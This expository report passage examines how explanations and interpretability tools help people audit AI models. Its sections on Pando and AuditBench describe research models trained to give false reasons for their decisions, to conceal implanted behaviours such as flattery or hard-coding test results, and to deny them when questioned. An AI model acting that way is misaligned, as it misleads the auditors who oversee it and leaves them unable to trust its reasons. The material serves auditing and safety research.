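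Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the task, and results from Mayne and colleagues support this. A patient record has a small number of named features, so an explanation that identifies the ones that mattered rules out many possibilities. When Mayne and colleagues used questions about social stereotypes written as ordinary text, normalized gain fell from 35.6 to 9.4 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and from 34.9 to 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Subject matter may also play a part, because gains were low on the moral dilemmas too, averaging 6.0 per cent across all 18 models, compared with 42.8 per cent on the diabetes records. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 per cent on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made observers' predictions worse.

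Karvonen and colleagues' selection of cases probably matters as well, because they kept only behaviour that a language model had flagged as unexpected. Such behaviour is less likely to have a cause that the model being tested would mention. In one case, a version of Qwen 3 8B with reasoning enabled had to pick shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its chain of thought it described the show as a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, so the show's popularity, though a plausible reason to pick it, was not the main cause.

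The trained explanations may have had a mixed effect because observers differed in how accurate they were without them. Suppose an explanation points to the right prediction 75 per cent of the time and observers always follow it. An observer who was right 60 per cent of the time will improve to 75, and one who was right 85 per cent will fall to 75. Real observers don't follow explanations blindly, but the same explanation can still help one and harm another. A developer who reports a gain should therefore name the observer and give its accuracy without the explanation.

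The favourable results on patient and income records suggest that explanations would also help an observer predict a lender's typical decisions, because loan applications, like those records, consist largely of named features. But an auditor is usually looking for untypical decisions, and the results for surprising behaviour are a better guide to those.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

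An explanation can predict a model's behaviour without describing its cause, although Mayne and colleagues describe a perfect score as perfectly faithful. Suppose the lender's model rejects people because of their debts but explains every rejection by their low savings. Applicants with large debts usually have low savings, so an observer who believes the explanation will usually predict correctly. Mayne and colleagues use real records, which keeps the inputs realistic but can also preserve such correlations. To expose the error, an auditor needs an application with large debts and large savings, even if few real applicants have both.

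A good average score can also hide a rare fault. Suppose an observer predicts a model's decisions on 1,000 pairs of loan applications, and explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 700 to 790, a normalized gain of 30 per cent. In 50 of the pairs, the applications differ only in a sentence about religion, and the model's decision changes in 2 of them. If the explanations mention only debts, the observer will predict no change and be right for 48 of the 50. Disclosing the influence of religion would have added at most 2 correct predictions, raising the normalized gain to no more than 30.7 per cent.

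Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. They also leave open whether their results would hold for a model that had a reason to hide its motives. The lender could report a separate score for the pairs that differ only in religion, and count how often observers predicted the decisions that changed. Because changes are this rare, the lender would need about 2,500 such pairs to observe 100 changed decisions.

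As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can run the model doesn't need to predict the effect of changing an input, because they can change it and see. An explanation is more valuable when it reveals a cause the observer hadn't considered. Simulation tests don't measure this, because the researchers give the observer the changed input.

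## Can people find faults using what the system exposes?

Unlike the observer in a simulation test, an auditor has to decide what to change without knowing whether there is a fault to find. Whether someone finds a fault in a loan model may depend on which applications they happen to try, however clear or baffling they find its explanations. To measure fault-finding, researchers therefore have to give people a system with a known fault and count how many find it.

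The fault may be a wrong answer in one case, such as rejecting a loan applicant who would have repaid. It may also be a bad rule that the model applies to every case, including many it decides correctly.

### Why clarity and trust are poor measures

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports that early studies of visual explanations typically asked people which explanation seemed more reasonable or which model they trusted more. Its experiments, with 950 online participants, suggest that such answers are not very informative. On a scale where 3 means fair and 4 means good, participants rated their understanding of an explanation method at 3.7 on average after an introduction to it. The average rose to 3.8 after they used the method, then fell to 3.5 when they learned how well they had done.

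The participants also said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. They liked having explanations, even though they did little better than chance with them in several of the tests.

Trust is an odd measure of an audit, because finding a fault should reduce it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who corrected a model's concepts classified birds more accurately than people who saw only its answers. They were also less inclined to agree that the system could do the task better than a novice. A developer who judged the two versions by that rating would have chosen the one that helped people less.

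### Noticing a wrong answer

A well-known series of experiments found that seeing how a model works can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The simplest model added a constant to

$350,000 × number of bathrooms + $1,000 × area in square feet

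Another version used eight features. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the model's predictions. The researchers chose flats for which the two versions almost always gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

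The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is absurd for such a small flat. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. This flat was invented, so it had no true price to measure errors against. The flat before it was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that flat, people who saw the formula made larger errors than people who saw a black box, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

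The result held in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, but not in a third, in which participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the flat itself. In a fourth experiment, they showed some participants a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula again corrected the price less than those who didn't, but among participants who were warned, the two groups did not differ significantly.

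These participants were pricing flats one after another, not auditing a model. The researchers did use the formula as an auditor would. They noticed its large weight on bathrooms and designed flats to exploit it, which they say would have been harder with a black box. A visible formula can therefore help someone looking for a weakness while distracting someone working through a list of cases.

Kim and colleagues tested more complicated explanations, with 50 people in each of 19 studies. The table covers four methods applied to photographs of birds. GradCAM produces a post-hoc heat map. The other three are meant to be self-explaining: BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, ProtoPNet is the prototype network described earlier, and ProtoTree makes a series of yes-or-no checks for stored bird parts.

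| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people judged correct | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people judged correct | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Success at picking the right answer from four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. If half of all predictions had been wrong, their judgments would have been right about 60 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and BagNet, and slightly more than half the time with the other two methods.

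For the last row, participants saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and chose the one they thought was right. The post-hoc method did best here, so the self-explaining designs had no consistent advantage. But this row covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. When the model was wrong, which is when an auditor most needs help, participants' success fell to 26.4 per cent for GradCAM and 32.0 per cent for BagNet, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

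BagNet always predicts the species with the most evidence on its map, so the maps contained the answer. But when participants only had to say which of four species BagNet had predicted, they succeeded 50.4 per cent of the time when its prediction was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong.

For ProtoTree, Kim and colleagues also asked people to point to the first step they disagreed with, which is close to what an auditor would do. Participants' accuracy was 52.8 per cent, statistically no different from the 50 per cent expected by chance. They understood how a decision tree works, scoring 86.5 per cent on a simple example. They probably struggled with the pictures, because the model's similarity scores had almost no correlation with people's own judgments of similarity (0.06).

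These results come from models several years old and from people who were not bird experts. The researchers also simplified the explanations considerably, for example by asking people to decide only the last two steps of the tree. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and didn't follow the process such models use to classify a picture. The objection is fair, but a developer who relies on it needs to test whether people do better with the full explanation. For a single ProtoPNet prediction, that includes ten prototypes with their heat maps, scores and weights.

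### Correcting the concepts

The 2026 study by Bogani and colleagues is a fairer test of concept bottlenecks. It used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. In one experiment, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without the model, with its answer, with its answer and concepts, or with concepts they could also edit to see whether the answer changed. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 80 per cent.

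On the emails, people scored 76 per cent alone, 81 per cent when they saw only the model's answer, and 83 per cent when they saw the concepts, whether or not they could edit them. The differences between the three kinds of help could be due to chance. But on the emails the model got wrong, people who saw concepts they could not edit were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer. This is some of the better evidence that a readable design helps people notice wrong answers, although the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

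On the sparrows, people who could edit the concepts scored 83 per cent and people shown only the answer scored 79, a difference that again could be chance. About a third of those who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's score to 86 per cent, and its lead over the answer-only group became barely statistically significant. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to edit may be more motivated, but they doubt that this explains the whole difference, because excluding participants who never edited had no effect in the email experiment.

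The participants changed 33 per cent of the sparrow concepts that the model had got wrong and 5 per cent of those it had got right. In the email experiment, where the concepts were more subjective, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. So people could tell wrong concepts from right ones to some extent, but they left at least two-thirds of the errors in place, even when the features were clearly visible in the picture.

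Experts may use such a system differently. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts made about half of their changes to correct errors and half to adjust features, and said they gave the model's predictions little weight. Bogani and colleagues point out that the expert study had no group working without the concepts, so it can't show whether the concepts helped.

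### Noticing a bad rule

A model can get correct answers by following a bad rule, so checking its answers one by one may never expose the rule. Researchers can study this by training a model to rely on something irrelevant.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps helped people predict the answers of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the model's answers, and most groups also saw heat maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new pictures without heat maps. The pictures were different in each round. By the third round, people who had never seen heat maps were right 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.1 per cent for people who had trained with GradCAM heat maps. A control group whose heat maps had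 nothing to do with the model scored 61.4 per cent, so having something extra to look at wasn't enough to improve predictions.

Heat maps also helped people predict the output of a leaf classifier, but none of the six methods helped with a model that often confused two species of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model but not which feature of that part mattered. A highlighted patch of snow is easy to interpret, but when the map highlights a fox's ear, people can't tell whether its size, shape or colour mattered. They also found that faithfulness scores from removal tests didn't predict which methods helped people, and some of the least useful methods had among the best scores.

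The husky experiment measures whether people absorbed the rule, but not whether they would have reported it as a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) came closer to an audit in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers with a planted rule, one that researchers deliberately train into a model so that they know the right explanation. The rule linked one class to an irrelevant cue: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the rule, they added the cue to pictures without it and required more than 85 per cent of the predictions to switch to the class linked to it.

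They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible irrelevant cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
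|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept test decided against the faulty model. The concept test measures how much a named concept affects the model's answers, so someone has to suspect the cue before the test can find it.

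Among people who were not given the warning, those shown heat maps or the concept test rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while those without explanations rated both at 4. Adebayo and colleagues are therefore a little too harsh in concluding that none of the explanations worked without the warning. But the faulty model's median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and probably wouldn't stop anybody from deploying it. People shown the influential training images rated every model 3, which suggests that the images made them more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

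The heat maps also produced false alarms. The researchers compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The four heat-map methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for the dog classifier that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for a classifier that ignored it. A highlighted tag would therefore have given an auditor little reason to think the model used it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown.

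A list of named concepts could make such a rule much easier to find, because the auditor can read the list. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, worked with classifiers that had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds partly by the background. In one of them, the five leading concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake", which a person without training can see are not parts of a bird.

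Six users reviewed the concepts from two kinds of model on two datasets and marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. They knew they were looking for irrelevant concepts, and no comparison group worked with an opaque model. The study therefore shows that people can use a list of the model's concepts, but not how much the list helps them.

Removing the marked concepts often didn't repair the model. Enouen and Galhotra found that accuracy on the group of pictures the model handled worst rose from 71.9 to 74.4 per cent for one model and fell from 25.8 to 13.9 per cent for the other. Ordinary retraining brought in new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo". Their own method, which gives more weight to pictures that break the link between background and bird, raised the figures to 79.4 and 51.9 per cent, although the second varied widely between sessions. *Rashomon Sets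 for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) lets users choose among many good prototype networks instead of retraining, and includes a study in which users corrected a model's biases this way.

The waterbird fault was easy to spot because the list named the concepts behind it. If religion affected a loan model through a concept called "mentions religion", an auditor would find it in minutes. But the auditor would see nothing wrong on the list if religion only changed the decimals of the "high debt" score.

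### Reading a language model's reasoning

People also have trouble finding faults in written reasoning. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) asked people which earlier step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one, and checked their answers against counterfactual measurements. Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42 per cent of the time. An auditor who reads a chain of thought as an ordinary argument may therefore misjudge which of its steps mattered.

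*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in reasoning about images. People and six AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found missing premises harder to detect than contradictions or invented facts. The lender's auditor faces this harder kind of error, since the reasoning about the two loan applications contained no contradiction but left out religion.

A more realistic test is the auditing game, in which an investigator tries to uncover a behaviour hidden in a model. In Anthropic's version, by Marks and colleagues in 2025, teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. Karvonen and colleagues describe the usual form, in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a quirk and conceal it, then measure how much a tool improves an investigator's results. The investigator is now often an AI system, as in *AuditBench* (2026), which has 56 models with hidden behaviours.

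Auditing games solve one of the main problems of fault-finding research, because the organisers know what there is to find. But if everyone investigates the same ordinary language model, the game can compare tools or kinds of access but not architectures. To test a claim about an architecture, some investigators would have to work on that architecture and others on an opaque one.

### Designing a convincing audit study

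A developer who claims that its loan model makes forbidden influences easier to find could test this by training several versions, each with a different planted rule, such as a preference connected with religion, a postcode or a particular phrase. As Adebayo and colleagues did, it should change the relevant detail and confirm that each model's decisions depend on it. Otherwise, auditors might fail to find a planted rule because the model never learned it.

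The auditors shouldn't know the rules or how many of the models are faulty. This matters because the warning in the dog experiment helped people use the concept test to reject the faulty model. Real auditors have some suspicions, so auditors in the test could receive the lender's policy, but not a hint that religion is the problem.

A comparison group should look for the same faults in an opaque model that is equally accurate and follows the planted rules just as strongly. If the opaque model followed a rule less consistently, the rule would be harder to find for reasons unrelated to readability. Both groups should also be able to change applications and rerun the model, since that is how researchers found the influence of religion. If auditors do better with the readable model only when they can't do this, its practical advantage is much smaller.

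The developer could add a third group that uses the readable model with its explanations hidden, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hid the formula for flat prices. If this group did as well as the group that saw the explanations, any advantage over the opaque model would have to come from something else, such as how the readable model responds to changed inputs.

All groups need the same time limit. With unlimited time, an auditor could try thousands of changes to either model, and the difference in readability might no longer affect the results. The limit should be similar to that of a real audit, and the researchers should record whether and when each auditor found the fault.

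Auditors should name the fault and supply two applications that demonstrate it, rather than rate the model. The researchers can then run both applications through the model to check the claim. A vague report that the model "may be biased" shouldn't count as a success, because it would be true of almost any model.

Some of the models should have no planted rule, so that the researchers can count false alarms. Suppose each group examines 20 faulty models and 20 sound ones:

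| | Faulty models reported | Sound models reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 57% |
| Opaque model | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 86% |

With the developer's design, auditors detected 80 per cent of faults instead of 60, but they also raised six times as many false alarms. A developer who published only the first column would leave out the false alarms. A lender who acted on the auditors' reports would spend much of its time repairing models that had no fault.

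Planted rules may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise by accident. *AuditBench* found that an AI investigator's success depended strongly on how researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that results on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. The developer should therefore plant rules by more than one training method and include any accidental faults it has confirmed in earlier versions of its model.

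## What can benchmarks with a known answer show?

Nobody knows exactly how an ordinary loan model decides, so researchers usually have to score explanations of it with indirect measures, such as removal tests. If they plant a known rule in the models, they can instead run many explanation tools on the same models and count how often each tool recovers the rule.

### Hidden decision trees

In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, plus several hundred more for extra checks. Each copy learned its own random rule for deciding whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. The input describes ten fields, of which five have two possible values (such as logging on or off) and five are numbers. The rule is a decision tree, a branching series of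 yes-or-no checks, that uses one to four of the fields. For example, one tree leads to "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

A third of the models learned only to answer yes or no. Another third learned to add the correct reason after the answer. The rest learned to give the correct answer with a false reason, taken from a different tree that used none of the same fields. In the example, such a model answers "yes" because of oversight, logging and risk, but cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score. A lender's model that decided by religion but always cited debt would be doing the same thing.

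Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95 per cent of unseen inputs. An AI agent then received ten inputs with a model's decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 others. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that seemed to fit the ten examples, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the rest. In some versions, the agent also received the model's stated reasons or the output of one internal tool for the same ten inputs. The researchers obtained each reason by starting the model's reply with its answer and the word "because" and letting the model continue.

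They fixed the inputs because an internal tool can get credit for something an auditor could have learned by simply asking the model. They also proved a limit on what a tool can add. Write D for the ten examples, V for the stated reasons, W for the tool's output, X for a new input and Y for the model's decision on it. If Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

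The mutual information on the right is the information about the decision that the tool's output adds to the examples, the reasons and the new input. If the output adds none, the gain is zero. But a real agent is not the best possible predictor, so it can also gain from a tool that only points out something it overlooked in the examples.

### Which tools helped

The table gives the percentage of decisions that the agent predicted correctly, averaged over rules of all sizes.

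| Given to the agent besides the ten examples | Models trained without reasons | Models trained on correct reasons | Models trained on false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
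| Circuit tracer | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it had learned to give correct reasons, and did slightly worse than the baseline when it had learned to give false ones. Gradients and RelP, a refinement of gradients, helped in all three groups. When the agent had only three examples, RelP's lead over the baseline grew to about 10 points for models that had not learned to give correct reasons.

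None of the other tools in the table raised accuracy by more than half a point. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one and reads off the words it makes most likely. The circuit tracer maps which features influence one another as the model produces its answer.

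Zhong and colleagues examined why the tools differed, using the importance scores for five fields of the car models. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule explained about 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores. For the logit lens, it explained only about 2 per cent, while the identity of the field explained 47 per cent. The logit lens therefore gave a field such as brand or colour much the same score whether or not it affected the model's decision.

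The gains in accuracy are modest, and the 90 per cent confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way. An ordinary program without internal access did nearly as well. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and took a vote among them. On the models with false reasons, it was right 78.5 per cent of the time, against 78.7 for RelP. The program had an advantage because it was designed for rules that are trees. Still, its result suggests that GPT-5.1 didn't use all the information in the examples, so beating the GPT-5.1 baseline doesn't prove that a tool found something only internal access could reveal.

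The internal tools had a clearer advantage in naming the right fields. On four-field rules, every method predicted poorly (at most 61 per cent correct), because such a tree contains 15 checks and ten examples aren't enough to determine them all. But the fields the agent named scored an F1 of 57 out of 100 with RelP and 34 without it. Identifying the fields matters more to the lender's auditor, who first needs to learn that religion plays any part and can work out the exact rule later.

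### Removing parts of synthetic birds

*Pando* tests tools on an ordinary language model. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) also tests image classifiers built to be explainable. Its pictures show 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, so the researchers could remove a single part cleanly and see how the classifier's output changed. The training pictures included birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures were familiar to the network.

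To compare different kinds of explanation, the researchers convert each one into an importance score for every part. For a heat map, they add up the heat inside the beak, the tail and so on. They then remove the parts one at a time and compare the scores with the fall in the logit for the bird's species:

correctness = (1 + ρ) / 2

where ρ is the rank correlation. If removing the tail matters most and the eyes least, an explanation that ranks all five parts in the right order gets 1, and one that reverses the order gets 0. Other tests check whether the prediction survives when only the parts marked as important remain, and whether an explanation for another species highlights the parts that the bird shares with that species.

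Among 24 combinations of network and explanation method, BagNet scored highest overall. B-cos networks, whose weights are designed to line up with the important parts of the input, also outperformed other methods on the same kind of network. ProtoPNet scored poorly on correctness and on telling species apart. Of 1,000 image patches it matched with a prototype, only 510 showed the same body part as the prototype, and 26.3 per cent of all the patches contained no part of the bird.

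Designs promoted with the same claim can therefore differ greatly. But a good score on these benchmarks doesn't show that people can use the explanations, as Kim and colleagues found in their experiments with BagNet's maps.

The answer key is also weaker than *Pando*'s. Hesse and colleagues know which parts distinguish the species, but they have to infer which parts a network uses by removing parts and seeing what changes. If a network can recognise a species by its beak or its tail alone, removing just one changes nothing, and a correct explanation that names both would get a lower score. The researchers acknowledge that the correctness test assumes each part acts separately, and they advise caution when comparing explanations of different kinds.

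### Networks with a known circuit

A planted rule specifies a model's intended behavior but not which parts of the network produce it. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models contain anything like a decision tree. To test tools meant to locate a mechanism, researchers need to plant the mechanism too.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to compute their answers through known circuits. For example, a program might multiply a number by 3 and then add 2, and the designers might want one particular component to hold the result of the multiplication. During training, they run the network on the inputs 1 and 4, then copy that component's value from the second run into the first. The output should change from 5 to 14. They also copy values from one run to the other for components that have no role in the program, and penalise the network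 if its output moves away from 5. They found that without this penalty, components outside the intended circuit still influenced the answer.

Even with the penalty, setting some components outside the planted circuits to zero had an effect. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that zeroing is widely considered an unreliable test.

Known circuits can settle comparisons that were previously unclear. On 16 of the networks, ACDC, which intervenes on connections to find the ones that matter, clearly beat an older method called subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons, which used circuits worked out by hand, showed no significant difference between the two methods.

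The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, combines one network with a known circuit and four ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, it has to fall back on a substitute. Researchers keep only the proposed circuit C, replace the rest of the network's values with values from a changed input, and calculate

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

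where m is the difference between the logits of two competing answers, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the whole network, 0 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit, then f is 0.75. The main score is the gap between f and 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so zero is best.

A circuit finder can do very well on the substitute and still fail badly where the answer is known. The most direct method measures the exact effect of replacing each connection. It had the best result for the older model GPT-2, a gap of only 0.02, on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". On the network with a known circuit for a simplified version of the same task, it ranked a true connection above a false one only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for random scores.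 The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different networks. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method did poorly because it had too few examples, or because testing connections one by one misses their joint effects.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Some improved on the earlier scores by averaging several methods or by discarding connections whose effect changed direction between samples. On multiple-choice questions, one combination reduced the gap for Qwen 2.5 from 0.05 to 0.04, but another new method had a gap of 0.45 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.09 for an existing one. The published table has no scores for the new methods on the known circuit, so it does not show whether they are better at finding the true mechanism.

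### Searching for hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, an investigator has to describe a model's hidden behaviour in words. This task is more open than choosing from a list of ten fields, which an auditor rarely has. The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, because people can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer.

The 14 behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected results. To implant each behaviour, the researchers trained some copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 on sample conversations that display it and others on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. After questioning a model, the investigator makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right.

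With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the network's internals. This tool had another language model write many varied text openings, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, success stayed at about 35 per cent, partly because it never used the tool in two-thirds of the runs.

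Internal tools helped only with some targets. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models given the stronger version, they lowered it by nearly 4 points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little overall, as in *Pando*. But the two benchmarks don't test quite the same thing. *AuditBench* applied both tools to 50 fixed, general prompts, while the investigator could aim its chat questions at anything it suspected. Also, none of the internal tools in *AuditBench* was a gradient method of the kind that helped in *Pando*.

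Sometimes a tool supplied the right evidence but the investigator didn't see what it meant. For a model that hard-coded test results, the autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output format of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never discovered the behaviour. An architecture could likewise expose a correct fact that doesn't help an auditor decide what to test next.

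Allowing ten guesses also raises the success rates, because an investigator needs to be right only once. Since every model has an implanted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

### Do results on planted rules carry over?

Minder and colleagues, cited in *AuditBench*, report that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's hidden states, which is one reason to expect planted behaviours to be easier to find than natural ones. How easily investigators find them also depends on the training. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, and 22.2 per cent of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger kind. That difference is larger than the difference between using chat alone and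 using the best tool.

A planted fault can also be harder to find than one that arises by accident. The models in *AuditBench* were trained to deny their faults, whereas a lender's model that picked up a religious preference from past decisions would probably have had no such training.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool's failures are informative even if its successes are not, because a tool that can't recover a simple planted rule is unlikely to work in a real audit. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument about small circuits. The argument is good for tools that don't depend on how the model learned the rule, but weaker for sparse autoencoders. The ones in *Pando* learned their features from Gemma before the fine-tuning, so they may have had no feature for a newly planted rule and still describe the model's older behavior quite well.

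Successes on these benchmarks are harder to generalise than failures. The rules in *Pando* refer to fields that each have their own words in the input, so summing the gradients over "logging" and "off" gives a sensible score for the logging field. A preference connected with religion might depend on a name, a charity and a neighbourhood mentioned in different parts of a loan application, and no single field would stand out.

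Like auditing games, most of these benchmarks are limited to ranking tools for ordinary transformers and don't rank architectures. FunnyBirds and rsbench are exceptions, but they cover small classifiers with a few visible parts or symbols.

A developer can also train a model to do well on a published benchmark. *Pando* shows how easy this could be. A third of its models give mostly correct reasons because the researchers trained them to recite the rule. They used the same procedure to train another third to give false reasons. A company that trained its model on similar rules could get excellent results without making the model's reasons any more reliable on loan applications.

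Tuning a tool, by contrast, seems to offer less room for this. Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent try 78 variations over about 25 hours, and the best was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps some test examples private so that developers can't fit to them, but the tasks are public.

### Comparing two architectures on the same rules

An independent tester could adapt *Pando*'s design to test an architecture. Suppose a developer claims that its loan model, which passes decisions through named concepts, is easier to audit than an ordinary network. The tester could write several hundred rules about loan applications and train one copy of each architecture on every rule, with the same examples and no training in giving reasons. An AI observer would see ten decisions by each copy and predict 90 more, with and without explanations.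 For the ordinary network, the explanations should come from the best available post-hoc tool, such as RelP, because a real auditor could use it too.

Suppose the observer's accuracy is as follows:

| | Examples only | Examples and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with RelP | 75% | 80% |
| Concept-based model | 78% | 84% |

The explanations added 6 points for the concept-based model and 5 for the other architecture, an advantage of 1 point. The developer could still advertise a lead of 4 points, 84 against 80, because the concept-based model was already 3 points ahead before the observer saw any explanation. Its decisions may simply be more regular. In *Pando*, averages over 240 models had a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Halving that margin would take about four times as many models, although training both architectures on the same rules should reduce the noise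 in the comparison.

Some of the rules should depend on information that no named concept covers, such as a sentence about religion. The concept-based model can follow such a rule only if the information passes through an unnamed variable or leaks into a named one. The tester would record both how many decisions the observer predicts and whether the observer names religion as a factor.

If the concept-based model can't learn the rule at all, that would count in its favour, because a lender wants a model that cannot use religion. *Pando*'s filter would hide this advantage, since it discards models that don't follow their rule. The tester should therefore publish how many copies of each architecture failed to learn each kind of rule.

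In another round, the tester could train both architectures to write false reasons after their answers, as Zhong and colleagues did. The concept scores should still reveal the true rule if the decision passes through them. If the observer does no better with those scores than with the ten examples alone, the architecture does not protect the auditor against a model that misstates its reasons. The tester would need to keep the rules and the wording of the applications secret until the developer had finalized the design. Otherwise, the developer could train the concept scores to look right on the test.

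## What evidence should a claim of auditability have to present?

None of the main rules and standards a lender is likely to encounter requires this kind of comparison. They call for systems that people can understand, but mostly leave developers and users to decide whether a system qualifies.

### What the rules ask for now

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, such as the lender, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, also requires instructions stating the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The requirement for explanations is much vaguer. The developer must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The company that supplies the loan model must therefore tell the lender how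 accurate the decisions are, but need not measure whether the listed reasons are the real ones.

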